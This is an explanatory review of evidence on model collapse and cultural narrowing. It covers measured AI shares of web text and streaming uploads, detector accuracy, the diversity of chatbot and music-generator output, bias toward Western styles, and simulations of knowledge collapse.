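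The experiment shows a pull in the outputs, not model collapse, because the models stayed frozen throughout. Both could still have depicted the prime minister on request after the last round. The pull could contribute to model collapse if people published such images and companies trained on them. The setup probably made it stronger than it is in ordinary use. A 50-word caption leaves out most of an image, and the instructions specified "vivid, artistic terms". Stable Diffusion XL also ran with a guidance setting of 7.5, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.13, a much stronger selection than Alemohammad and colleagues used for their digits.

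*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar loop that included photographs of faces with different emotions. From the second round onwards, consecutive images were generally very alike. This confirms that individual runs settle quickly, but not that different runs end with similar images.

### From faces and digits to a music genre

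Searches of the preprint literature in late 2026 found no experiment that repeatedly retrains a music or audio generator on its own output. *MADlibs* (2026) notes that little research examines what large music models can produce at all. Models such as Meta's MusicGen represent explicit musical features internally, but researchers have had trouble steering them to produce those features. So even if a model represents a tuning system internally, users may not be able to get a song in that tuning.

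None of the image experiments above followed a named art style or regional tradition over generations either. The nearest evidence is in *Resisting epistemic loss in AI image generation* (Safir, Blackwell and Debnath, 2026), a reply to Hintze and colleagues. In an earlier project, Safir, Blackwell and Debnath had tried to reproduce works by the Bangladeshi painter S. M. Sultan with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. The model misrepresented everyday objects and clothing, such as the *boti* (a kitchen blade) and the *lungi* (a wrapped garment), and replaced local motifs with others. Long prompts and prompts in local languages did not solve the problem. This qualitative test of one model shows that it failed to produce a style on request, but does not show a loss over time.

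Some of the image results should carry over to music, because sampling error and selection affect pictures and sounds alike. A music service that favors its most polished tracks would also raise quality while covering a narrower range of music. The rates of loss may differ, since they depend on the model, the size of the corpus and the strength of selection, and nobody has measured them for songs.

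Rare musical features would be harder to measure than digits were. Alemohammad and colleagues had to replace the standard network behind FID when they turned from faces to digits, because digits aren't quite natural images. Music would need a network that can distinguish the relevant differences. One trained mostly on Western pop might give the same embedding to a third sung by a seperewa singer and a third played on a piano. Recall would then stay perfect even if the generated music no longer contained any correctly tuned thirds.

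A count of labels could mislead in a similar way. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly retrained a generator on small pictures of clothing and accessories, some of which they perturbed between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labeled over a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Because the bag category was loosely bounded, the perturbations had moved other items into it, while also making the real bags less typical. Similarly, the number of tracks tagged "ghazal" on a music platform could hold steady while songs that a ghazal singer would recognize as ghazals became scarce.

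The most basic difference is that a genre depends on what people do as well as how it sounds, whereas the digit 7 is defined by its shape. The eshuva are prayers, and a recording that sounded exactly like one would not be a prayer. The image experiments also compare each generation with a fixed set of real images, but a living tradition has no fixed set because it changes as people play it. If recordings from the 1960s were the standard, a new way of playing the seperewa would count as an error, as a model's mistake would. Musicians in the tradition could tell the new style from the mistake, so an experiment on a genre would need them as judges.

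## How much of the web and of music platforms is AI-generated

In the experiments with text and images, researchers chose how much AI output went into each new training set, from 3.3% to 100%. Estimates published in 2026 put the AI-generated share of the real web at 10% to 50%, and they differ mainly because the researchers counted different things.

### Four counts of AI-written text

Three of the four counts use pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text for training language models. All four depend on *detectors*, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a model wrote it.

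*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. In the latest crawl, the detector Open Pangram flagged 10% of the pages as substantially written or edited by AI. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, it flagged 35%.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector but included every language and corrected for the detector's errors. It estimates that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

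In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new material. They drew 33 monthly samples, from August 2022 to May 2025, of pages the Internet Archive had just copied for the first time, with at most one page per site. They kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, the commercial detector Pangram v3 classified about 35% of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

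The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Graphite sampled 55,400 dated English articles from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three AI detectors. Graphite estimated that AI had produced most of the text in 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 48% after two years, and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

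| Count | Material | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page each, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

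These figures are all far below a 2022 Europol report's estimate that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

All four counts include at least some text that a person wrote and a model then edited, so they overstate how much of the new material comes from models alone. An edited page about a village's songs may contain knowledge that only its author had, even if the model removed the author's dialect.

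### New pages and old pages

The AI-generated share is much lower for all English pages than for recent ones because many pages are older than ChatGPT. For example, if about a quarter of the sampled pages are from after ChatGPT's release, and the detector flags 35% of those and 1% of older pages, roughly its rate before the release, it will flag about 10% of the whole sample.

The proportion of new pages that are AI-generated is unknown because most pages have no date. According to the methodology for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10 to 15% of pages in a crawl have a publication date in their code, and these are not a random subset. Dates are probably most common on news stories and blog posts, where Graphite found so much AI text. If so, 35% is an overestimate for new pages in general.

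Pew points out that its 35% matches the result from Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is partly a coincidence. Pew's figure covers pages from November 2022 onward, including early months with little AI text, while theirs covers new sites in the first half of 2025. Pew also counted pages, so a site with thousands of pages could affect the result more than a site with one.

Graphite's figure has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) said this may mean machine writing has reached a limit, at least for now, and Graphite suspects that publishers held back because AI articles do badly in search results. But the share of AI text on the web as a whole is still rising. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

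These findings are compatible, because if half of new pages are AI-written but only a quarter of existing ones are, the overall share keeps rising as new pages join or replace old ones. Growth was slower in the earlier period partly because hardly anyone was publishing AI text at the start of that period. Some of the later growth may also come from shop and business pages, which Graphite leaves out.

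### Commercial sites, small sites and other languages

In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 9.4% of pages on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, 1.0% on .edu and 0.8% on .gov. The .gov figure is imprecise because it comes from about five flagged pages out of 669. Visokay and colleagues' estimates are much higher, but the domains rank in the same order, with 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov.

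Differences in the mix of pages explain only about a fifth of the gap between .com and .gov. Adjusting every group to the same mix of languages, text lengths and positions in the web's network of links narrowed the gap from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. The adjusted figures for .gov and .edu are uncertain, because these addresses have few pages of some kinds and the model had to predict the missing values.

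Money probably explains most of the difference. Graphite notes that companies use AI articles to attract visitors without paying a human writer hundreds of dollars per article. Universities and government offices have less to gain from this. The age of the pages may also matter, since old government reports and course pages can stay online for decades and neither study adjusted for age.

AI text is most common on sites that few important sites link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate a share of 11.6% in the best-connected group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% in the least connected group. The two least connected groups, which include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a pizza restaurant and an Elks Lodge in Florida, account for about 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021.

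A fan's site about a local song tradition probably also belongs to one of these groups. That does not mean its owner uses AI, since much of the other material in the group comes from small businesses. A developer who takes fewer pages from little-known sites to avoid AI text would also lose many human-made pages like this fan's.

Pew, Graphite, and Dolezal and colleagues counted only English text. In the count that includes other languages, 32.8% of purely English pages contain AI text, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The gap was less than one percentage point in February 2023. The 17.0% figure is an average over all other languages, so most new text in a particular small language could still be synthetic. None of the counts separates machine-translated pages, which matter most for small languages.

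### What detector errors do to the counts

Detectors flag some human texts, which are called *false positives*, and miss some AI texts. The share of AI texts that a detector catches is its *sensitivity*. If it flags a share F of all pages, and has a false positive rate of a and a sensitivity of b, the true share of AI pages is

(F − a)/(b − a).

Pew's figure of 10% includes some human-written text, because the detector, Open Pangram, wrongly flags about 1% of such text as AI-generated. It also misses some AI-generated text. If it catches 72.5%, its rate for fully AI-generated English text in benchmark tests compiled by Visokay and colleagues, the corrected share is 12.6%. That is still far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for English pages, although both teams used this detector on the same archive only weeks apart.

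Page length may explain part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded about 42% of captured pages, mostly because they had too little text. If Pew's sample contained such pages at the same rate and none of them were AI-written, an AI share of 32.8% among the longer pages would be only 19% of all pages. The teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page. Pew's threshold was chosen to give results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector, and it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' threshold flagged 4.5% of purely English pages from before 2022. Pew's stricter threshold probably missed more AI text, but nobody has measured how much more.

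The larger estimate depends heavily on one detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues also ran Binoculars on pages containing English. Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. In their fitted model, it flagged human and AI pages at almost the same rate, so it provided little information. Open Pangram's sensitivity varied between 66% and 100% across English test collections, and using a value at either end would change the estimate considerably.

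The uncertainty is even greater outside English. In a multilingual test, Open Pangram detected only 36% of AI texts, all of which came from 2023 models. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample are in languages absent from the researchers' test data. At a sensitivity of 36%, the estimate of 17.0% means that correctly flagged pages make up about 6% of the total. If the real sensitivity were 70%, the same flags would mean that about 9% of pages are AI-generated. For pages that mix English with another language, the false positive rate was 28.5%, so a developer who removed every flagged page would discard a lot of human writing.

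Commercial detectors seem to do better. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Graphite's three detectors flagged between 1.4 and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, and missed on average between 0.07 and 2% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But Graphite did not test model drafts that a person had rewritten, and detectors can disagree sharply about mixed writing. In a test on texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%.

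A detector's estimate for a large collection can be useful even when its verdict on a single page is unreliable. Pew compared Open Pangram with Pangram's commercial model on 62,370 pages, and the two models agreed on 96%. Both classify most pages as human, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. If the two models flagged similar numbers of pages as AI-generated, these figures imply that they agreed on only about half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

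Being flagged by an AI detector can be serious for a writer. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. In their account of the case, Visokay and colleagues note that the writer denies using AI and that there is no conclusive finding.

Word counts also point to a real increase in AI text. Bestvater and colleagues counted features typical of chatbots in pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, long dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Use of a set of words that models favor, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0 per 10,000, with most of the rise occurring by early 2024. People may have picked up some of these habits in their own writing, so word counts cannot replace a detector.

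### Is the English web becoming more alike?

Dolezal and colleagues used their monthly samples to test six common beliefs about how AI text affects the web, including that it shrinks the range of ideas. To test this one, they turned each page into an embedding and calculated the average similarity between pairs of pages, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Pairs of AI pages averaged 0.070 and pairs of other pages 0.053, making the AI pages 33% more similar. Both values are close to zero, so two random pages of either kind had little in common.

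The effect on the whole web would be smaller than 33%. If the similarity between an AI page and a human page falls halfway between these values, average similarity in a month when 35% of new sites are AI-written would be about 0.059, or 12% higher than in a month with no AI-written sites.

Pages were more similar to one another in months with more AI text, with a correlation of 0.47. But AI text became more common almost throughout the period from 2022 to 2025, so anything else that changed steadily in those years would also correlate with it. For example, the Internet Archive might have found more shop pages over time, and shop pages resemble one another whoever writes them. The direct comparison between AI and human pages has a similar weakness, because people may use AI more for some topics than for others. A stronger test would compare AI and human pages of the same kind on the same topic.

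The researchers found no significant loss of stylistic variety, which they measured by how many three-letter sequences two pages shared. The correlation between this overlap and the amount of AI text was 0.24, which could have arisen by chance (p = 0.17). But with only 33 months of data, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, so the data do not rule out a link as strong as the one for meaning. An average over all pairs of pages would also hardly change if a rare dialect disappeared from the sample.

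AI pages had an average positive sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other pages. The tests found no significant association between AI text and factual errors, missing links to sources or padded writing. The public is more pessimistic. In a survey of US adults, 83% leaned towards agreeing that individual writing styles were giving way to a uniform voice, a higher share than for any of the other five beliefs in the survey.

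### AI tracks on music services

The longest public data series on AI-generated music comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run its own AI detector since the beginning of 2025. Deezer counts only fully AI-generated tracks.

| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | 10% |
| April 2025 | about 20,000 | 18% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% |
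| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

The number of AI tracks grew ninefold in a year and a half, then hardly changed between June and October. The first daily count and the June figures come from the music blog A Journal of Musical Things, and the October figures come from Wendel (2026), *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. The other figures, which run up to April 2026, come from ChannelNews' *AI Music Floods Streaming Platforms*.

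So far, AI tracks have been added to human music instead of replacing it. Ingham (2026), in *The AI Music Streaming Flood*, calculates from Deezer's figures that people uploaded about 90,000 tracks not flagged as AI-generated each day in January 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026. In the terms of the mathematical studies, this is accumulation, because the human share of uploads fell from 90% to 56% but the number of human tracks did not fall. However, the 95,000 include tracks made partly with AI and any AI tracks the detector missed, and a stable total could hide a decline in a small genre.

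Apple Music reports a similar imbalance between supply and demand. According to AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*, an Apple Music vice president said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks the service receives are fully AI-generated, but that these tracks account for less than 0.5% of listening. On Deezer, AI tracks make up 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer judged up to 85% of these streams fraudulent in 2025, which means someone probably used bots to collect royalties. If 85% of all AI streams were fraudulent, real people playing AI tracks would account for 0.15 to 0.45% of Deezer's streams.

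This is only partly reassuring. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the figure doesn't show how much people would listen to them if the service promoted them. Most human music also goes almost unheard. According to data from the research company Luminate, cited by Ingham, streaming services held 253 million tracks at the end of 2025. About 55 million of these had no plays that year, and 88% had fewer than 1,000. Many recordings of minor traditions are probably among them, so we can't use low listening figures to tell unwanted AI tracks from rare human ones.

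Many services divide royalties by each artist's share of total streams (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026), so AI tracks can reduce what musicians earn. On Deezer, where AI tracks get 3% of streams, musicians could lose at most 3% of their royalties on average even if Deezer paid for every AI stream, and it withholds payment for the fraudulent ones.

In October 2026, nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In a survey of a different group, streaming users across eight countries, 74% thought they had none. The contrast suggests that many listeners don't notice AI music in their playlists. In a blind test the year before, 97% of participants could not tell two AI songs from one human song.

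The 57% of people with AI-generated songs in their playlists may have very few of them. If everyone had 500 songs in their playlists and each song had a 0.17% chance of being AI-generated, 57% of people would have at least one AI-generated song.

### Images

The figures for text and music can't be used to estimate how many images are AI-generated, because people have different reasons to generate pictures and post them in different places. Dolezal and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that comparable web-scale counts for other media were urgently needed, and described earlier work on AI images and video as limited to parts of the web, such as particular social media platforms. A count from one platform is weak evidence about a training corpus that draws on many. Image corpora are also harder to categorize because a human photograph may have an AI-written caption, or an AI-generated image a human-written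 one.

### From uploads to training data

The AI share of a music service's uploads covers only new arrivals, while its catalogue also contains decades of older recordings. Deezer had detected 42 million AI tracks by August 2026. If its catalogue started at Luminate's total for all services and then grew by Deezer's 170,000 tracks a day, it would have held about 294 million tracks by then, 14% of them AI-generated. The share would be larger if Deezer's catalogue is smaller.

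The AI-generated share of a training corpus depends on how the developer selects material. A company that copies a music platform's whole catalogue gets the same share of AI-generated songs as the catalogue, while one that selects songs by popularity gets a share closer to that of AI-generated music in total listening. For text, a developer who combines equal amounts from a 2021 crawl and the August 2026 crawl would have about 12% AI text, instead of the 24% in the August 2026 crawl alone. One who favors well-connected sites would have even less, and one who collects only recent articles could have a corpus that is about half AI text.

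These choices can make a large difference to a rare style. In the earlier example, a style whose share the models kept halving settled at 2h/(1 + h) of its original share, where h is the human part of each new batch. With the measured shares, the formula gives:

| Each new batch resembles | AI share | The style keeps |
|---|---|---|
| What people stream on Deezer | 1–3% | about 99% |
| Deezer's catalogue, by the rough estimate | 14% | 92% |
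| New English sites in mid-2025 | 35% | 79% |
| New English articles in early 2026 | 50% | 67% |

The halving is an assumption, so these figures are not forecasts. But even at the highest measured share of AI-generated content, a style that people keep making would retain two thirds of its former share of the data. Rare content disappeared fastest in experiments that used no fresh human data.

The averages could be badly wrong for a particular genre. If musicians upload two new ghazals a day and other people upload twenty AI-generated ones, 91% of new ghazals are AI-generated, even on a service where half of all uploads are human-made. Deezer's totals do not show how AI tracks are spread across genres, languages or countries. Deezer already labels individual tracks, so it could count them by genre. A count for ghazals would be more useful than another total for the whole platform.

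## How varied AI output is and how it affects what people make

The estimates of how much of its share a rare style would keep are based on the assumption that models produce the style half as often as it appears in their training data. If models produced a style as often as people do, no amount of AI material would change its share. The available audits measure how varied a model's output is overall, not how often it produces individual styles. Overall variety is a useful clue, but a model with varied output can still leave out a particular dialect or song form.

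### Chatbots compared with a web search

The largest audit of text is *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), by a team led by the University of Copenhagen. It tested 27 language models on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. The team put each topic into 200 request templates based on real users' prompts, such as a request for an essay. Each model answered each request twice, once from memory and once with *retrieval*, where software first finds relevant web pages for the model to use. This produced 1.7 million responses.

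A language model split the responses into about 70 million claims. Other software then grouped claims that implied each other, so two wordings of the same claim counted as one. For each model and topic, the researchers calculated the *Hill–Shannon diversity*, which is e raised to the power of the entropy. Ten equally common claims give a score of 10. If one of the ten makes up 91% of the output and the others 1% each, the score is about 1.65.

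A larger sample contains more rare claims, so the researchers also had to make the samples comparable. They used the claims that occurred only once or twice to estimate how complete each sample was, much as in the estimate of missing Irish reels, and then cut down the more complete samples to match the others.

A typical model's variety score was about 940 from memory and 1,600 with retrieval. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. GPT-5, the most varied model in the test, scored 2,621, so the search results were 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reported that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but GPT-5 is actually about 16% less varied when measured against Google's score. The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample was less complete than the others.

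Output became more varied from one version to the next in every model family except Qwen, and GPT-5 and Gemma 3 improved the most. These are 2025 models, so the gap may be smaller today.

Large models produced less varied output than small ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and therefore repeat themselves. Small models may also score higher because they make more mistakes, and the score counts each different false claim as variety.

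For rare culture, the results by country matter more than the totals. The team compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the models' answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for none did they reflect the local articles significantly more. All the prompts were in English, so a French speaker asking in French might get different answers. Retrieval helped most for countries where the search results, which the team gathered from the United States, were varied.

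The test covered only topics with a reasonably developed article on English Wikipedia, which excluded obscure ones such as a village's song tradition. It therefore shows how models treat less common claims about well-known subjects.

### Where the sameness comes from

Companies first train a *base model*, which only continues text, and then turn it into an assistant. They usually start with *instruction tuning*, which trains the model on examples of requests and good answers. Later steps reward answers that people prefer or that can be checked as correct. Many researchers blame this later training for repetitive output.

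Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar the embeddings of the answers to each question were. After instruction tuning alone, the average similarity was above 0.7 for most questions, and the answers read like paraphrases of each other. Later training steps raised the similarity only slightly.

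The researchers then studied metaphors, where repetition is easy to count. They had three base models complete the phrase "time is a". Llama 3.1 produced varied metaphors, including a rubber band and a worm. But when the text began with "Sure! Happy to help", as an assistant's answer might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, 85% of OLMo 3's metaphors and 76% of Qwen3's compared time to a thief.

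Fortier and colleagues conclude that the sameness is already present in the base model and that instruction tuning reveals it. Their results also suggest that the base model can produce much more varied text than users of the finished assistant normally see. Base models may have picked up some of the sameness from older chatbots, because recent web text contains many chatbot answers. The researchers mention this as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. This would be a real case of recursive training narrowing a model's output, but they did not examine the training data.

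Including unusual metaphors as examples in the prompt moderately reduced the repetition, while including well-known ones could increase it. Examples about nature led to more metaphors about mist and seeds, so the prompts partly replaced one set of repeated metaphors with another. This method helps only people who already know what they want and can supply examples.

Adding unusual examples to the training data also had less effect than one might expect. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model was still more likely to compare time to a river, and it learned the sandwich metaphor only after the team included five to seven copies. A single example was enough to reinforce a metaphor the model already tended to use. If styles work the same way, a few examples of a rare one may have little effect, even if a developer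 includes them deliberately. But this experiment covered only five topics and one small model.

Measurements of how varied AI output is depend partly on what is counted. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) repeatedly asked two small models to list twenty languages. Italian came up 508 times and sign languages only once, although about 72 million people use a sign language and 68 million speak Italian. The comparison is partly unfair, because those 72 million people use many different sign languages.

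### Music datasets and attempts to adapt models

Music models are trained on a very uneven selection of recordings. In the survey of research datasets by Mehta and colleagues, pop made up 20.7% of the hours and rock 17%, but folk only about 2%, less than half its share of the recordings in MusicBrainz. About half of the papers they reviewed represented music as written notes, which often can't show the tunings and ornaments of African or South Asian music.

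The team works at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. The university's *Identifying bias in generative music models* (2025) reports a related survey in which only 5.7% of the hours came from non-Western genres, including 0.9% from South Asia and 0.3% from Africa. The earlier survey's figure for the Global South was 14.6%. The figures probably differ because one survey counted by region and the other by genre. Latin American rock, for example, could count as Global South by region but Western by genre.

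Researchers on the same project tried to teach two open models, MusicGen and Mustango, two musical traditions that the models handled badly. They trained *adapters*, small networks added to a model, while keeping the main model fixed. The training data was nearly 18 hours of Hindustani classical music and 97 hours of Turkish makam, a system of melodic modes. People who knew the traditions then rated the output.

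After adaptation, Mustango improved by 8% on Hindustani music but became less creative in makam, even though its training data had five times as much makam as Hindustani music. MusicGen improved by 4% on makam. The adapted models also became worse at Western music, so a developer who wanted one model for all genres would have to accept worse results in some of them.

Training a model on one musical tradition may help it with a related one. *CultureMERT* (2025) reports that further training on Turkish makam helped a model analyze Carnatic music from southern India, and that training on Carnatic music helped it analyze makam. Both traditions use improvisation and intervals smaller than a semitone. The model was built to recognize music, so it is uncertain whether a generator would benefit in the same way.

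### Music generators in 2026

*MADlibs*, from November 2026, is the broadest recent test of music generators. The researchers ran three open models, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, with five prompting methods and 10,000 prompts per method. One method left the prompt empty, another combined a mood, a style and an instrument, and the rest filled sentence patterns with musical words. Software measured the tempo, key, instruments, loudness and silences in the generated tracks. The researchers compared these tracks with 10,000 human-made ones from a collection of freely licensed music.

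The choice of model affected the music more than the prompting method did. The models tended to fall back on certain tempos, leave no silences and overuse standard band line-ups. The researchers expect commercial music to be more varied than their human sample, in which case the test understates the gap in variety between human music and the models' music.

The comparison of models and prompts provides less evidence about what a determined user could achieve. It compared whole collections of prompts, and several of the prompting methods took their words from the same set of music descriptions. Two such collections can produce the same average tempo even if each prompt strongly affects its own track. The comparison also covered only instrumental music and did not test named rare genres.

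*SongSong* (2026), a Chinese project, examined AI-generated music for *ci*, song lyrics from the Song dynasty, about a thousand years ago. It reports that the commercial services Suno and SkyMusic set the lyrics almost entirely as pop songs, and that giving the services recordings in the right style hardly helped. A model built for *ci* scored much higher on style, but people preferred the pop versions when they judged the results as ordinary music. A company that improves its generator according to general listeners' ratings could therefore push it further from the tradition.

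Music generators change their output when users name a genre. In *MMGenre* (2026), software correctly identified the requested genre of Suno's singing samples 76% of the time, and had it among its top three guesses 92% of the time. This shows that Suno's genres differ from one another, but not that they resemble the real ones. For example, software could easily distinguish a pop melody played on a sitar from heavy metal, even if the user had asked for traditional sitar music.

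Developers' own tests rarely establish how varied AI output is. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) gives expert preferences for eight broad genres, including rock, electronic music, and jazz and blues. In a separate automatic test with 300 Chinese and 300 English inputs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the songs matched the requested tags. Automatic judging may work for punk, but it is risky for folk traditions because *UniVerse* (2026) found that models that listen to music are poor at identifying regional styles and rely too much on accompanying text.

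Most of the evidence on named regional genres still comes from the 2025 test by Solak and colleagues, who used Suno's version 4. The Qwen report compares its model with a newer version, Suno 5.5. Repeating the 2025 test on current versions would show whether the gap between regional genres and others is narrowing, and the dataset is public.

### Regional images and dialects

Evidence on regional image styles is mostly qualitative. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) summarizes a study by Qadri and colleagues, which found that image generators failed to depict some cultural objects and fell back on dominant defaults and clichés for non-Western cultures. The failed attempts to reproduce S. M. Sultan's paintings are consistent with this finding, but neither result measures how often styles go missing.

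Researchers have tested how chatbots respond to dialects more often than whether chatbots can write them. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) describes an evaluation in which responses to non-standard varieties of English contained 19% more stereotyping and 25% more demeaning content than responses to Standard American English, and comprehension failures were 9% more common. Speakers who get worse answers in their own dialect have a reason to switch to the standard language, and they also read more standard English when a chatbot answers in it.

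### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI suggestions change what people write. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, none of whom had lived in another country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one about a favorite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking a boss for leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. They could accept a suggestion by pressing one key.

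The model's initial suggestions reflected Western assumptions. It always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food and Christmas as the first festival. Most participants ignored these suggestions. Overall, the model supplied about 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays and 42% in the American participants' essays.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
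| Software correctly identifies the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Software correctly identifies the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The researchers compared each country's AI-assisted essays with the other country's unassisted essays to see which group's writing had shifted. The AI suggestions brought Indian essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American ones, nearly twice as far as they brought American essays toward unassisted Indian ones (0.12).

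The content changed as well. Indians writing about Diwali without AI mentioned earthen lamps and the worship of the goddess Laxmi. Those writing with AI often replaced such details with family gatherings, sweets and happiness. One person writing without AI explained how to cook Malabar-style biryani, while those using AI tended to praise biryani's rich flavors. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because grammatical errors did not fall more among Indians than among Americans.

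The type–token ratio of the Indian writers' essays rose to the American level, so individual essays used more varied words even as the essays as a group became more alike. An audit that examined the essays one at a time would have recorded an improvement and missed the growing similarity between them.

The effect on people's choices was much less clear. Sushi appeared as a favorite food in three of the assisted Indian essays and in none of the others. The share of writers who chose Christmas rose only from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36. The statistical tests for similarity also overstate the certainty of their results, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

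A single model wrote about half of the assisted text in the experiment, so some convergence was almost inevitable. The researchers did not check whether anyone wrote differently after the assistance ended. The experiment shows how AI suggestions can change the texts that people publish, which is enough to affect future training data, but they would affect the culture itself only if people kept the new writing habits.

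### The loop that needs no retraining

*Technohybridism* divides such a lasting change into four steps: generation, selection, uptake and persistence. A model might suggest "rich flavors and spices" for an essay on biryani. The writer accepts the phrase, readers start using it, and eventually it appears in cookbooks and on menus. Unlike the *training loop* behind model collapse, this *social loop* could run for years on a single model without retraining.

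There is some evidence that people adopt chatbots' vocabulary. *Technohybridism* cites a preprint by Yakura and colleagues, who found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. In their experiments, people adopted a chatbot's word choices after brief exposure. But some of the words that became more common in speech might have spread anyway, so researchers need to estimate that ordinary change before attributing the rest to AI. Adopting a word is also a much smaller change than abandoning a dialect.

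The two loops need different remedies. A developer can interrupt the training loop by removing AI text from the corpus, but this does not stop the social loop. A sentence that someone writes under a chatbot's influence is still human writing, so a detector should not flag it.

The social loop also weakens the estimate that a style keeps two thirds of its share even if half of all new articles are AI-written. That estimate assumes that people keep writing in the style as often as before. If they write in it a fifth less often, the style keeps only 53% of its share.

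### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Peterson simulated the social loop in which people can choose where to get their knowledge. The simulation represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve with somewhat thick tails, where common ideas lie in the middle and rare ones at the edges. In each round, 25 people each decide whether to buy a sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI sample or do nothing. In the standard version, the AI never returns a sample more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which excludes over 40% of the curve.

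All the samples go into a common pool, and the latest 100 determine what the public believes. People earn more the further their own sample moves public belief towards the truth. They cannot know in advance how far it will move, so they estimate the value of each source from earlier rounds. If everyone uses AI, they neglect the edges of the curve, so samples from the whole curve become more valuable and people have a reason to return to them.

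Every ten rounds, a new generation takes the existing public belief as the full range of what there is to know. Peterson measures the distance between belief and truth on a scale from 0, for identical curves, to 1, for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones and 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper, which Peterson reports as 2.3 times further from the truth. With a 50% discount, the distance is 0.40. Peterson reports this as 3.2 times further, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09, so one of those numbers seems to be wrong.

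The result depends heavily on how narrow the AI's output is. If the output covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean, the effect is minimal. Without new generations, the distribution of people's beliefs loses its tails but doesn't keep narrowing. People who quickly learn how valuable each source is can also compensate for a larger discount on AI content.

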